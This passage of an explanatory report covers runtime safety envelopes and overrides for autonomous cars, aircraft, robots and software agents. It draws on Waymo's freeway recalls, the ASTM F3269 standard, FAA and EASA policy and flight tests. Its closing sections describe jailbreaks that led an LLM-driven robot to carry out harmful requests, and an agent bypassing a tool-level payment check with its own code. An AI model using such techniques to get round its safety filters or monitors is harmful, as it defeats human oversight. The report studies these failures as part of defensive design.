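Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. This is the stopping-distance calculation for the car and the wall, with the wall moved to where the front car would stop.

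If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one, the required following distance is 79 metres. If the rear car can also brake at 8, the distance falls to 19 metres. If the design had to allow for the front car stopping dead, the front car's braking distance would no longer be subtracted, and the original 79 metres would become 135. RSS excludes that case as something a driver need not reasonably expect.

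Choosing these figures is the main difficulty. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast argued in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that braking varies too much with slopes, tyres and road surfaces for one set of figures to cover them all. Worst-case values would make the car drive very cautiously and would still not guarantee safety in every situation. In the example, a wet road that cut the rear car's reliable braking from 4 to 3 m/s² would raise the required distance from 79 to 119 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long. Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing road conditions into many small categories, each with its own figures.

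A more basic objection is that a car can be blameless and still kill somebody. A child who runs into the road may fall outside the model's definition of reasonable behaviour. Supporters of RSS can reply that no car can be absolutely safe in traffic, and that a car must still avoid a crash when it can, whoever is at fault. The formula also makes the assumptions public, so a regulator can dispute a particular braking figure without interpreting a neural network. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard from 2022, follows this approach by listing the kinds of assumption that a developer should make about other road users, but it does not set their values.

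The guarantee therefore depends on how people drive. An evaluator would need traffic data to tell whether drivers in a particular city brake and change lanes within the assumed limits.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Somebody has to specify what makes a lane closed before the rule "Do not drive in a closed lane" can define a region of states. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of US freeways.

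NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, lists thirteen entries into freeway construction zones that spring. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure. Waymo gave two possible causes: the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is an error about the state, like those caused by frozen sensors, whereas wrong priorities are an error in the rules. The filing does not give the cause of each entry, so outsiders can't tell how many better perception alone would have prevented.

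Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame that week. Another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, and Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder.

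California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling the operations an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The traffic break shows why these rules are hard to enumerate. A car that overtakes on an empty shoulder may keep a safe distance from every other vehicle, but it is still wrong to overtake, because the police are holding traffic back for a reason the car may be unable to detect. A designer can write a rule for traffic breaks after the event, as for cones, ramp signs and hand signals. But road crews and police improvise, and a human driver can usually work out what they want even when the arrangement is new.

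### A good record with a gap in it

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Waymo calculates that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies that Waymo's cars were in about 185 such crashes. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have been.

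An independent study supports a large reduction, though with older data. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes the study, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, although Waymo's rate was higher in one of them, Austin.

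Waymo could have this record even if its set of rules were incomplete. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn closures, so those events add nothing to its crash count. But with eleven entries and no collisions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is still 24% per entry. The people at risk are construction workers on foot beside fast traffic.

An average crash rate also depends on which dangers are common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 56.7 million miles in which Waymo's largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, and freeways are built to avoid intersections. According to an older version of Waymo's data page, its human benchmarks are for surface streets. The DMV therefore had good reason to restrict Waymo's freeway driving without disputing the overall figures. The ban might cause more crashes than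 it prevents if it sends passengers back to human drivers, but surface-street figures can't show whether it does.

### Finding the missing rules

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for missing rules before operation. In STPA, a widely used method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, they take each command the controller can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the example of the car and the wall, full braking would be dangerous with a lorry close behind, which the original rule ignores. Stopping the braking too soon would be dangerous on a slope, where the car would roll on once it released the brakes. The method still depends on somebody thinking of conditions such as the lorry and the slope.

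Software can help with the search. Zheng and colleagues describe specification mining, in which a program proposes rules, and suggest using failures found in testing to correct them. They expect large AI models to help extract requirements from documents and point out missing assumptions. However, engineers have to check that every proposed rule is consistent with the others, is linked to an actual requirement, and fits how the system behaves. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping specifications under version control and updating them along with the model.

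Near misses reveal omissions that analysis did not find. On 22 September 2025, Waymo found the first known school-bus event through its own monitoring, without a citation or a collision. Its engineers identified the cause in October and began to install the update on 5 November.

Near misses can also be used to estimate roughly how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. Under a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking, this chance is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 1,000 near misses and 30 kinds have occurred only once, the next near miss has about a 3% chance of being of a kind not yet logged. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so a company that moves from city streets to freeways has to start counting again.

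Until the rules are good enough, an operator can restrict the conditions in which the system is allowed to run, known as its operational design domain. In the flooding recall, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. For closed freeway lanes, it has taken all 4,488 vehicles off freeways while it works on a remedy. The freeway restriction works even if nobody fully understands the failure, because a car that never uses the freeway can't enter a closed lane there. It is also easy to enforce with a map. Weather limits are harder to enforce because a storm can arrive during a trip, and the car then has to get out of conditions it is not approved for.

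KQED reports that the DMV will lift the freeway restriction once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The autumn incidents happened about once every 3.6 days. If they occurred independently, 11 days of normal freeway service without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 109 such days. Waymo can't do that driving in California while the restriction lasts, so it will have to make its case with simulation, tests off the public freeways or driving in other states.

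## What certifiers, test pilots and operators accept

Once engineers are satisfied with their envelope, they still need someone else's approval. For civil aircraft, this comes from an aviation authority, such as the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Air forces approve their own test flights. Pilots and operators then have to accept the protection too, because they can often switch it off if they dislike it.

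According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, existing rules require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard. An override helps with the second requirement. A delivery drone whose filter turned it back on every trip would meet that requirement but fail the first by never completing a delivery. Even an authority that fully trusted the override would therefore want evidence that the learned controller does its job.

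The amount of evidence certifiers require depends on how severe a failure could be. Engineers rate the possible failures of each function on a five-step scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and the rating sets a design assurance level. Level A, for catastrophic failures, requires the most rigorous development and checking.

### The standard for unverified functions

The main published standard for the override design in aviation is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced one from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. It is intended for uncrewed aircraft but, according to its text, may also suit parts of crewed ones.

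F3269 calls the primary controller the "complex function". The term covers anything not developed under accepted aerospace practices, such as a neural network or a car part whose maker won't release the source code. It can also cover a person. An appendix on ground-collision avoidance treats the pilot as the unassured function because, according to a footnote, a pilot's licence does not account for all the ways people fail.

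Four trusted components surround the complex function: a monitor, a switch, one or more backup controllers and an input manager. The input manager checks data before the monitor or a backup controller can use it. It discards impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with each other and with known models of behaviour. It must also report the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on.

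The designer sets two boundaries. When the system crosses the inner one, the monitor switches control to a backup controller. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and crossing it counts as a failure of the runtime assurance as a whole, even if nothing has crashed.

ASTM also requires the designer to work out where the protection applies, which it calls coverage:

coverage = (states where some backup works) ∩ (states where some monitor works)

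The symbol ∩ means that a state must belong to both sets. Suppose a drone's monitor can detect trouble only in daylight, and its only backup is a parachute that needs 30 metres of height to open. The coverage is then daylight flight above 30 metres. Since the designer must keep the system within its coverage, this drone could never take off. It needs a second backup for the first 30 metres, such as an immediate landing.

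Designers must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. Slagel and colleagues show what such an analysis can look like in one of their machine-checked proofs. Two drones fly towards each other, and the backup moves one of them sideways. The backup has to take over before the gap between them shrinks to

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

Here D is the required separation, V is each drone's top speed, A is the sideways acceleration and τ is the longest time between checks. With a separation of 50 metres, a top speed of 20 metres per second and an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a monitor that checks every tenth of a second must act at 254 metres, and one that checks once a second must act at 290 metres. The proof does not hold if the checks are 5 seconds or more apart.

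ASTM uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In F3269, the warnings against chatter and frequent false alarms are recommendations, and so is the advice not to use an override to make up for a badly designed complex function. A manufacturer could therefore meet every requirement while relying on the override to make up for a poor network.

Authorities do not have to accept a published standard. When the 2021 edition was written, ASTM noted that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. An FAA software specialist helped draft that edition, and the FAA's roadmap says the agency will use industry standards "as appropriate". Meanwhile, the FAA has been settling requirements with individual companies, project by project.

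### How much the learned part still has to prove

The drafters, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explained their reasoning in a 2021 paper, *ASTM F3269*. Engineers first decide which assurance level the complex function would need on its own, and the components around it must then meet that level. If a network's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level A, but the network itself doesn't have to. The paper also cites earlier work in which the network's developers could get partial credit for any assurance they had done.

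NASA researchers Brat and Pai (2023) gave the FAA stricter advice in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. They recommend that an override not relieve developers of any duty to assure the learned part. In their view, the authority has to judge the whole system, and a well-tested network is an extra defence against interactions nobody foresaw. They think this fits the spirit of ASTM's advice about poor designs, because somebody has to examine a network to know whether it is poor.

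The stricter position is difficult to apply in practice. Developers would have less need for an override if they could produce the usual evidence for a neural network, and the FAA's roadmap explains why they can't. In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can trace each low-level requirement back to a higher one and explain why it is there. A network's weights come from training data and have no such explanation. The network's possible failures are also hard to list, because its abnormal behaviour may be impossible to identify beforehand. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing and says new assurance methods will be necessary.

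A 2024 NASA report describes the kinds of evidence an authority might ask for. It deals mainly with fixed networks trained on labelled examples, but many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which provides no list of correct answers to test against.

### The FAA's position

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, although the detailed guidance needs to be expanded. It treats learning AI as a research topic that may need new rules.

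Even for a fixed network, each new version has to go through safety assurance. This conflicts with one of the main attractions of the override design, since ASTM lists the ability to change the complex function quickly after certification among its benefits. The FAA allows for effort "proportional" to the revision, so a developer could argue that an override justifies a lighter review, though nothing in the roadmap guarantees one.

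Nagarajan and colleagues describe a version of ASTM's machine-learning autopilot example in which the autopilot keeps learning in flight. A conventional backup takes over if the autopilot attempts something unsafe, and the human pilot can disconnect both. The FAA specialist among the drafters contributed the example, but three years later the FAA still classed such systems as research.

The FAA wants developers to begin with functions whose failure would be minor, and to gain experience on small drones and experimental aircraft. An FAA presentation (2024) lists runtime assurance under supporting research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a project that ran until September 2024. It assessed runtime assurance among other ways to reduce risk and still called for new standards and certification processes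 specific to AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also planned to tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early in development.

Research has begun on AI systems at the highest assurance level, DAL A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a structured safety argument for one that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

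### Europe and the joint standard

EASA allows an override to supplement the assurance work on the network, but not to replace it. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model performs on new data. It also asks for explanations that suit the people who use the system. If some risk remains after this work, the developer can reduce it by monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation.

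EASA's longer-term plans are more specific than the FAA's, which gave no dates. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA expected pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

European rules for small and medium-sized drones already give operators another reason to use an override. The requirements for the aircraft depend on the risk of the operation, and an override can lower that risk by limiting where the aircraft can come down. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo aircraft that flies over unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses a geofence, the monitor ends the flight before it can reach a populated area, even though the cargo will probably be lost. Nobody therefore has to prove that the autopilot is fit to fly over populated areas.

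American and European engineers are also writing a joint standard for the learned part, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International (2025) reported that the committee, formed in 2019, had published a statement of concerns and a list of definitions, and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The standard covers the development of systems that use machine learning, so it would fill the gap that F3269 leaves. The two would work well together because ARP6983 would cover the evidence about the network, while F3269 covers the components that limit the effects of its mistakes.

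### When one fault defeats both parts

The disagreement over the learned part is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Suppose a learned controller causes a hazard once in 10,000 flight hours, and the override fails to stop one hazard in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, the accident rate is

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

That is one accident in a billion hours, the threshold for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. Neither part is anywhere near that good alone.

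But some hazards may also disable the override. Ice on a shared sensor could mislead the network and the monitor together. If λ is the hazard rate, q is the share of ordinary hazards that the override misses, and c is the share of hazards that defeat both parts, the accident rate becomes

λ(c + (1 − c)q)

If c is 1%, the rate is about one per million hours, a thousand times too high. The table gives the expected number of accidents in a billion flight hours.

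| Hazards that defeat both parts | Override misses 1 in 100,000 of the rest | Override misses 1 in 1,000,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 100.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 1,000.1 |

In the bottom row, making the learned controller ten times better prevents 90% of accidents, because every figure in the table is proportional to that controller's hazard rate, while making the override ten times better prevents about one in a thousand. This is the best argument for Brat and Pai's position. They also recommend keeping the monitor as independent as possible of the system it observes, and ensuring that no condition that makes that system fail also disables the monitor or the backup.

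The shared failures are also the hardest part to measure. About 30,000 hours without a hazard would show, with 95% confidence, that the learned controller causes no more than one hazard per 10,000 hours, and ten test aircraft could fly that in a year or two. Showing that the override misses no more than one hazard in 100,000 takes about 300,000 successful interventions. Engineers can provoke hazards in simulation and in flight to test the override, and can replace some of these tests with proofs. But a provoked hazard reveals a shared weakness only if somebody thought to include its cause. To find the other weaknesses without provoking hazards, a fleet would have to meet 300,000 natural ones. At one per 10,000 hours, that would take three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly.

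The calculation also assumes that the controller rarely needs the override. If it needed the override just once an hour, the same override would fail to prevent one accident every 100,000 hours on average.

### A network with a table behind it

Collision avoidance for drones offers a way to rely less on the network's average performance. ACAS Xu, whose networks appeared in the Black-Box Simplex tests, was designed as a lookup table that scores each possible turn for each combination of distance, speeds and headings. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many certified flight computers, so researchers trained a set of small networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space.

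The networks agree with the table in most situations, but an authority has approved only the table's logic. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining the networks with part of the table. Engineers divide the possible encounters into small regions and try to prove, for each one, that the network's advice is consistent with the table's. In flight, the aircraft uses the network where the proof succeeded and the stored part of the table everywhere else.

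If the proof succeeded for 95% of a 2-gigabyte table, the aircraft would need to carry only the remaining 100 megabytes, along with the networks and a record of which regions had been proven. The monitor is unusually simple because it only looks up whether the current encounter lies in a proven region and doesn't have to predict a collision.

This satisfies an evaluator better than most overrides do, since the proof covers the network's advice as well as its consequences. It works because the table already gives a trusted answer for every situation. A network trained to outperform the table would fail the comparison wherever it had improved on it, and a network that uses camera images to steer has no table to be compared with. Any error in the table would also carry over to the network, which has to reproduce it to pass.

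### Neural networks in flight

Test organisations have let neural networks fly aircraft since the 1990s, with a person ready to take over. In December 1998, Boeing and the US Air Force flew adaptive neural-network software twice on the X-36, a small tailless research aircraft, to test whether the software could compensate for failed control surfaces. The pilot was on the ground, so only the aircraft was at risk in a crash.

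NASA and Boeing then put networks in a modified F-15 with a pilot aboard. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009. In the first phase, networks estimated how the aircraft was responding to its controls. By 2003 the networks were updating those estimates in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of them. In the second phase, with test flights from 2006 to 2008, a network that kept learning helped produce the control commands.

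The pilots flew with simulated damage and faults, both with and without the network. The network clearly improved control of the aircraft's pitch after structural damage. With faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional rolling oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. Later changes to the network brought large improvements. Emami and colleagues list unpredictable behaviour under unexpected faults among the problems the programme exposed, which supports the FAA's caution about systems that learn in operation.

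The X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the Guardrails filter, has flown with AI agents in much more demanding conditions. In the 2023 dogfight tests, safety pilots on board could disable the agent at any time but never had to. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat while AI flew the aircraft at more than 550 miles an hour against a crewed jet. His willingness to fly shows his confidence in the whole test arrangement, of which the agent was only one part.

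In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, steering by live data from an infrared sensor. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, also reports a second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. This programme is more relevant to supervising learned controllers than the Guardrails flights, in which a human was the primary controller. The Air Force has not said how often the rules intervened or whether the agent ever broke a limit.

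In July 2026, DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit called VENOM. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can change between human and AI control with a switch.

In all of these crewed tests, the evaluators accepted a human as the last backup, which F3269 allows. A test pilot can recognise trouble that no engineer put into a rule, such as a manoeuvre that looks wrong. But a pilot reacts more slowly than a monitor, and nobody can verify a pilot to level A. The arrangement also won't carry over to the aircraft these tests are helping to develop, which will have no pilot aboard to serve as the backup. Copp reports that the Air Force planned more than 1,000 uncrewed AI-enabled warplanes, the first operating by 2028.

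### Getting from the first test to the next

A developer without a flight record has trouble getting permission for the flights needed to establish one. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call this the "trust gap" in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. People are reluctant to allow more testing of AI systems because the systems haven't yet been tested enough to earn their trust.

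One proposal for spacecraft is a series of tests, each more realistic than the last. The learned controller runs first in a simple simulation, then in a detailed one, then on the actual flight processor, and then with real sensors and actuators. Robots can imitate the spacecraft's motion before the controller goes into orbit. At each stage, the controller's commands must affect what it senses next. Traditional tests often play back recorded data, which would show that the software runs but not how its decisions affect the spacecraft.

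In orbit, a filter enforces the hard limits, and a separate "watchdog" monitors the network's internals for signs that its performance is about to drop. The first task is also a cautious choice because the controller turns the spacecraft without changing its orbit. A mistake might point the solar panels or antenna the wrong way but is unlikely to cause a collision.

An override is useful even if the regulator gives it no formal credit, because it makes early tests less dangerous, and those tests produce the evidence about the network that the FAA and EASA want.

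### What pilots and co-workers want

The people who use a protection judge it by different standards from the authorities that can require it. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed US Air Force F-16 pilots about the ground-collision avoidance system during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally trusted it. Its reliable performance, and above all the lives it had saved, increased their trust, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. They did not think an activation would harm a pilot's reputation.

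The pilots, who can switch the system off, also kept a healthy scepticism about it. Less reassuringly, the interviews suggested that the display cue showing when an automatic recovery is getting close could change how pilots fly. A pilot who uses the cue to judge how low to go is relying on an emergency protection in routine flying, much as a network trained behind a filter may learn to rely on the filter.

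Interviews can show why pilots accept a system, but they don't measure how accurately pilots can predict what it will do. The FAA writes in its roadmap that pilots need a solid understanding of how automation normally works and how it malfunctions. An envelope alone does not give them this understanding. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a human colleague, partly because pilots might then expect it to fail as a person would.

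Research on robots suggests that people who work beside a machine want more than predictable motion. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways for a robot arm to reach for an object while working with a person. Functional motion only had to reach the object without hitting anything. Predictable motion followed the path a person would expect. Legible motion exaggerated its direction early on to show which object the robot was reaching for.

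People coordinated best with the legible robot and worst with the functional one. They seem to have cared less about whether the arm took the path they expected than about learning early where it was going. A filter that only prevents collisions still allows functional motion. The experiment studied people coordinating with a robot from moment to moment, so it provides little evidence about what a certifier needs.

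### The risks that come with the override

An override can cause accidents as well as prevent them. If it activates by mistake once in 1,000 flight hours, and one in 100,000 of those activations ends in a crash, it will cause one crash per 100 million hours. That is ten times the permitted rate, even if the override stops every real hazard. Brat and Pai therefore want developers to include the monitor's own failures in the aircraft's safety analysis. They also want evidence that the monitor behaves properly once connected to the other systems and does not give attackers a new way in.

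Evaluators disagree about how many false alarms are tolerable. Brat and Pai suggest that a more critical function may justify more of them. The designers of Auto GCAS gave priority to avoiding them because an annoyed pilot can turn the system off. The difference partly reflects whether a pilot or a neural network is flying, although the operator of a neural network might also turn off an annoying monitor.

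When monitors recommend different actions, F3269 requires an arbitrator to choose between them, and the arbitrator needs the same assurance level as the other components. Nagarajan and colleagues say that arbitration between multiple monitors and backups needs more research.

The last objection is that an override may make developers less careful with the learned part. If they accept a network that causes a hazard every 100 hours instead of every 10,000, the accident rate rises a hundredfold, even though the safety proof for the monitor and backup stays the same. An evaluator could guard against this by limiting how often the override may activate and requiring the developer to report every activation. Brat and Pai already recommend recording the monitor's data for analysis after each flight.

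## Applying the design to general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses software or machines to carry out many kinds of task. Supervising one requires the same parts as supervising the car driving towards a wall: a state, a model of what each command does to that state, a safe set, a monitor and a backup. When the agent moves a robot, most of these parts carry over unchanged, because a robot arm has a position and a speed whatever program moves it.

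### Robots that take instructions in words

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the banana", and outputs movements for a robot. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a barrier filter on one of these models, π0.5, without retraining it. The filter builds a map of occupied space from depth sensors, then computes a safety margin h for every free point by solving Poisson's equation:

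∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

Here f is negative everywhere. If f is constant, h behaves like the temperature in a room that is heated evenly while every obstacle is kept at zero degrees. Between two parallel walls 2 metres apart, with f = −2, the margin h at x metres from one wall is x(2 − x), which is 1 in the middle and 0 at each wall. The barrier rule limits how fast any part of the arm, or any object in its grip, may reduce that margin. The filter uses a coarse 3-centimetre grid across the workspace and a 1-centimetre grid around the task. This takes 8.5 milliseconds to process. A 1-centimetre grid everywhere would take 262 milliseconds, which is too slow for moving obstacles.

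Wilkinson and colleagues ran each method 1,600 times on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in cluttered scenes.

| Filter | Task completed | No collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| Older filter, protects the gripper only | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

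The full filter allowed a third as many collisions as the older one, but the rate of safe completions was about the same. In the tasks that varied the target object, it cut completions from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the model sometimes kept trying to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. On a real arm, the filter ran 150 times a second, while the model issued new movements 10 times a second. The arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a failure rate.

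One part of this envelope does depend on what the instruction means. The arm has to touch the banana, so the filter must remove the banana from its map of obstacles. In *VLPSA*, an object detector finds the target named in the task. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) gets the target from the supervised model. A few of the model's attention heads, components that weigh different regions of the image, reliably locate the object the arm is about to approach, and the filter treats everything else as an obstacle. This is fast enough to repeat at every step, but it makes the monitor depend on the controller it supervises. If the model mistook somebody's hand for the cup, the filter would presumably stop treating the hand as an obstacle.

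Other filters accept safety rules written in natural language. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested such filters in 50 scenes per task. The filters reduced collisions, but the collision rate stayed high on the grabbing and wiping tasks when the filter worked from images instead of receiving the obstacles' positions.

A robot can block a fire exit without touching anything, so geometry alone cannot define this hazard as it can a collision. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that handles rules against such hazards. The designer writes general rules in ordinary language, which in the tests were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A separate language model, which never receives the user's messages, uses these rules and the robot's current map to write specific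 rules in temporal logic, such as never going to the region in front of the exit. A conventional algorithm then checks the robot's plan against the specific rules and replaces any plan that fails.

The tests used a wheeled robot whose planner ran on GPT-4o. Ravichandran and colleagues gave it 70 harmful requests, such as knocking a shelf onto a bystander, in each of three types of simulated environment. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. With the strongest jailbreak, the robot complied with 92.3% of the requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The second figure rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal rules and map. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed every safe task. None of 35 attacks on a real robot succeeded, though at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as high as 8%.

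Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot will follow the temporal-logic rules whatever plan the language model proposes. The remaining failures therefore happened because the separate model that writes the rules, which is itself unverified, had missed a rule or written a wrong one. For example, it sometimes did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When it wrote the rules without first reasoning step by step, successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The proof also assumes an accurate map. In one trial, where the planner had been told to find a person and run into them, RoboGuard let the robot search freely until a person appeared on the map, and only then wrote a rule against approaching them.

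### A purchasing agent, part by part

For an agent that works only with software, engineers have to define every part of the envelope without relying on physics. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a small firm and may spend at most $500 a day. Today, $300 of its payments have settled and $150 are pending, and it asks to pay another $80.

The state has to include pending payments. A check that counts only settled money gets $300 + $80 = $380 and passes the request, but the day's total reaches $530 once everything settles. A check that also counts the $150 pending gets $530 before the payment is made and blocks the request. Pending money is like the car's speed. It hasn't broken any rule yet, but the system is already committed to its effect.

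The model of consequences says what each tool does to the state. A payment adds to the pending amount, settlement moves money from pending to settled, and a cancellation removes it. The safety margin is then

m = 500 − settled − pending

Settlement leaves m unchanged, just as full braking leaves the car's margin unchanged. Only a new payment reduces it. If the monitor rejects every payment larger than m, which is $50 here, the total can never exceed $500, whatever the agent requests. If payments can settle at up to 5% more than the authorised amount, as foreign-currency payments might, the designer treats the excess as a disturbance, and the largest safe payment falls from $50 to about $40.

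Some of this is easier in software than on a road. The ledger gives the exact balance, with no sensor noise, and the agent can wait for the monitor to finish because, unlike a car, it isn't moving towards an obstacle. Monitoring is harder when several copies of the agent share an account. Two requests for $40 that arrive together would each pass against a margin of $50, so the monitor has to reserve the money for one before it checks the next.

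Now suppose the agent asks to pay $40 to a fraudster. The total is $340 counting only settled money and $490 including pending money, so the payment passes both checks. The limit still caps the firm's loss at $500 a day, but the ledger has no variable for whether a recipient is honest, and no instrument measures it. The designer can use a substitute, such as whether the firm has paid the recipient before. A rule that allows payments only to previous recipients blocks unknown fraudsters, but it also blocks every honest new supplier and lets through a fraudster the firm has already paid.

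The monitor also has to cover every way the agent can send money, because a check on the payment tool achieves little if the agent can write a short program that bypasses it. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules inside the operating system, below individual tools. For each rule in its test, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 produced two runs that followed the rule and three that broke it. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that check prompts or tool calls detected between 34% and 40%.

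The simplest backup is to refuse the payment. That is fine when the agent is buying stationery, but not when it is paying an insurance premium due today. The agent can sometimes cancel an order or restore a deleted file, but it cannot take back an email that somebody has read. It can also ask the owner, which works for a single request but fails when too many arrive at once, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut.

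### Rules for tool calls

Most current systems for software agents are closer to the $500 check than to a full envelope. They intercept each tool call, compare it with a list of rules, and block it if it breaks one. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, have the model reconsider or carry out a fixed action. One example rule requires confirmation before any transfer to someone outside the user's family.

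Wang and colleagues tested their rules partly on a simulated household robot directed by a language model. Depending on the category of hazard, the robot without rules carried out up to 79% of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. With the rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the dangers, so the result shows only that rules can stop hazards that somebody has already described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a sample of cases, those rules caught about 71% of the robot's hazards.

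Companies can use a language model to translate their existing written policies into rules, but *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that it is unsafe to enforce the raw translations. One policy clause required the user to be authenticated before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could start. NOMOS uses an ordinary program to check the draft rules for such defects. It repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

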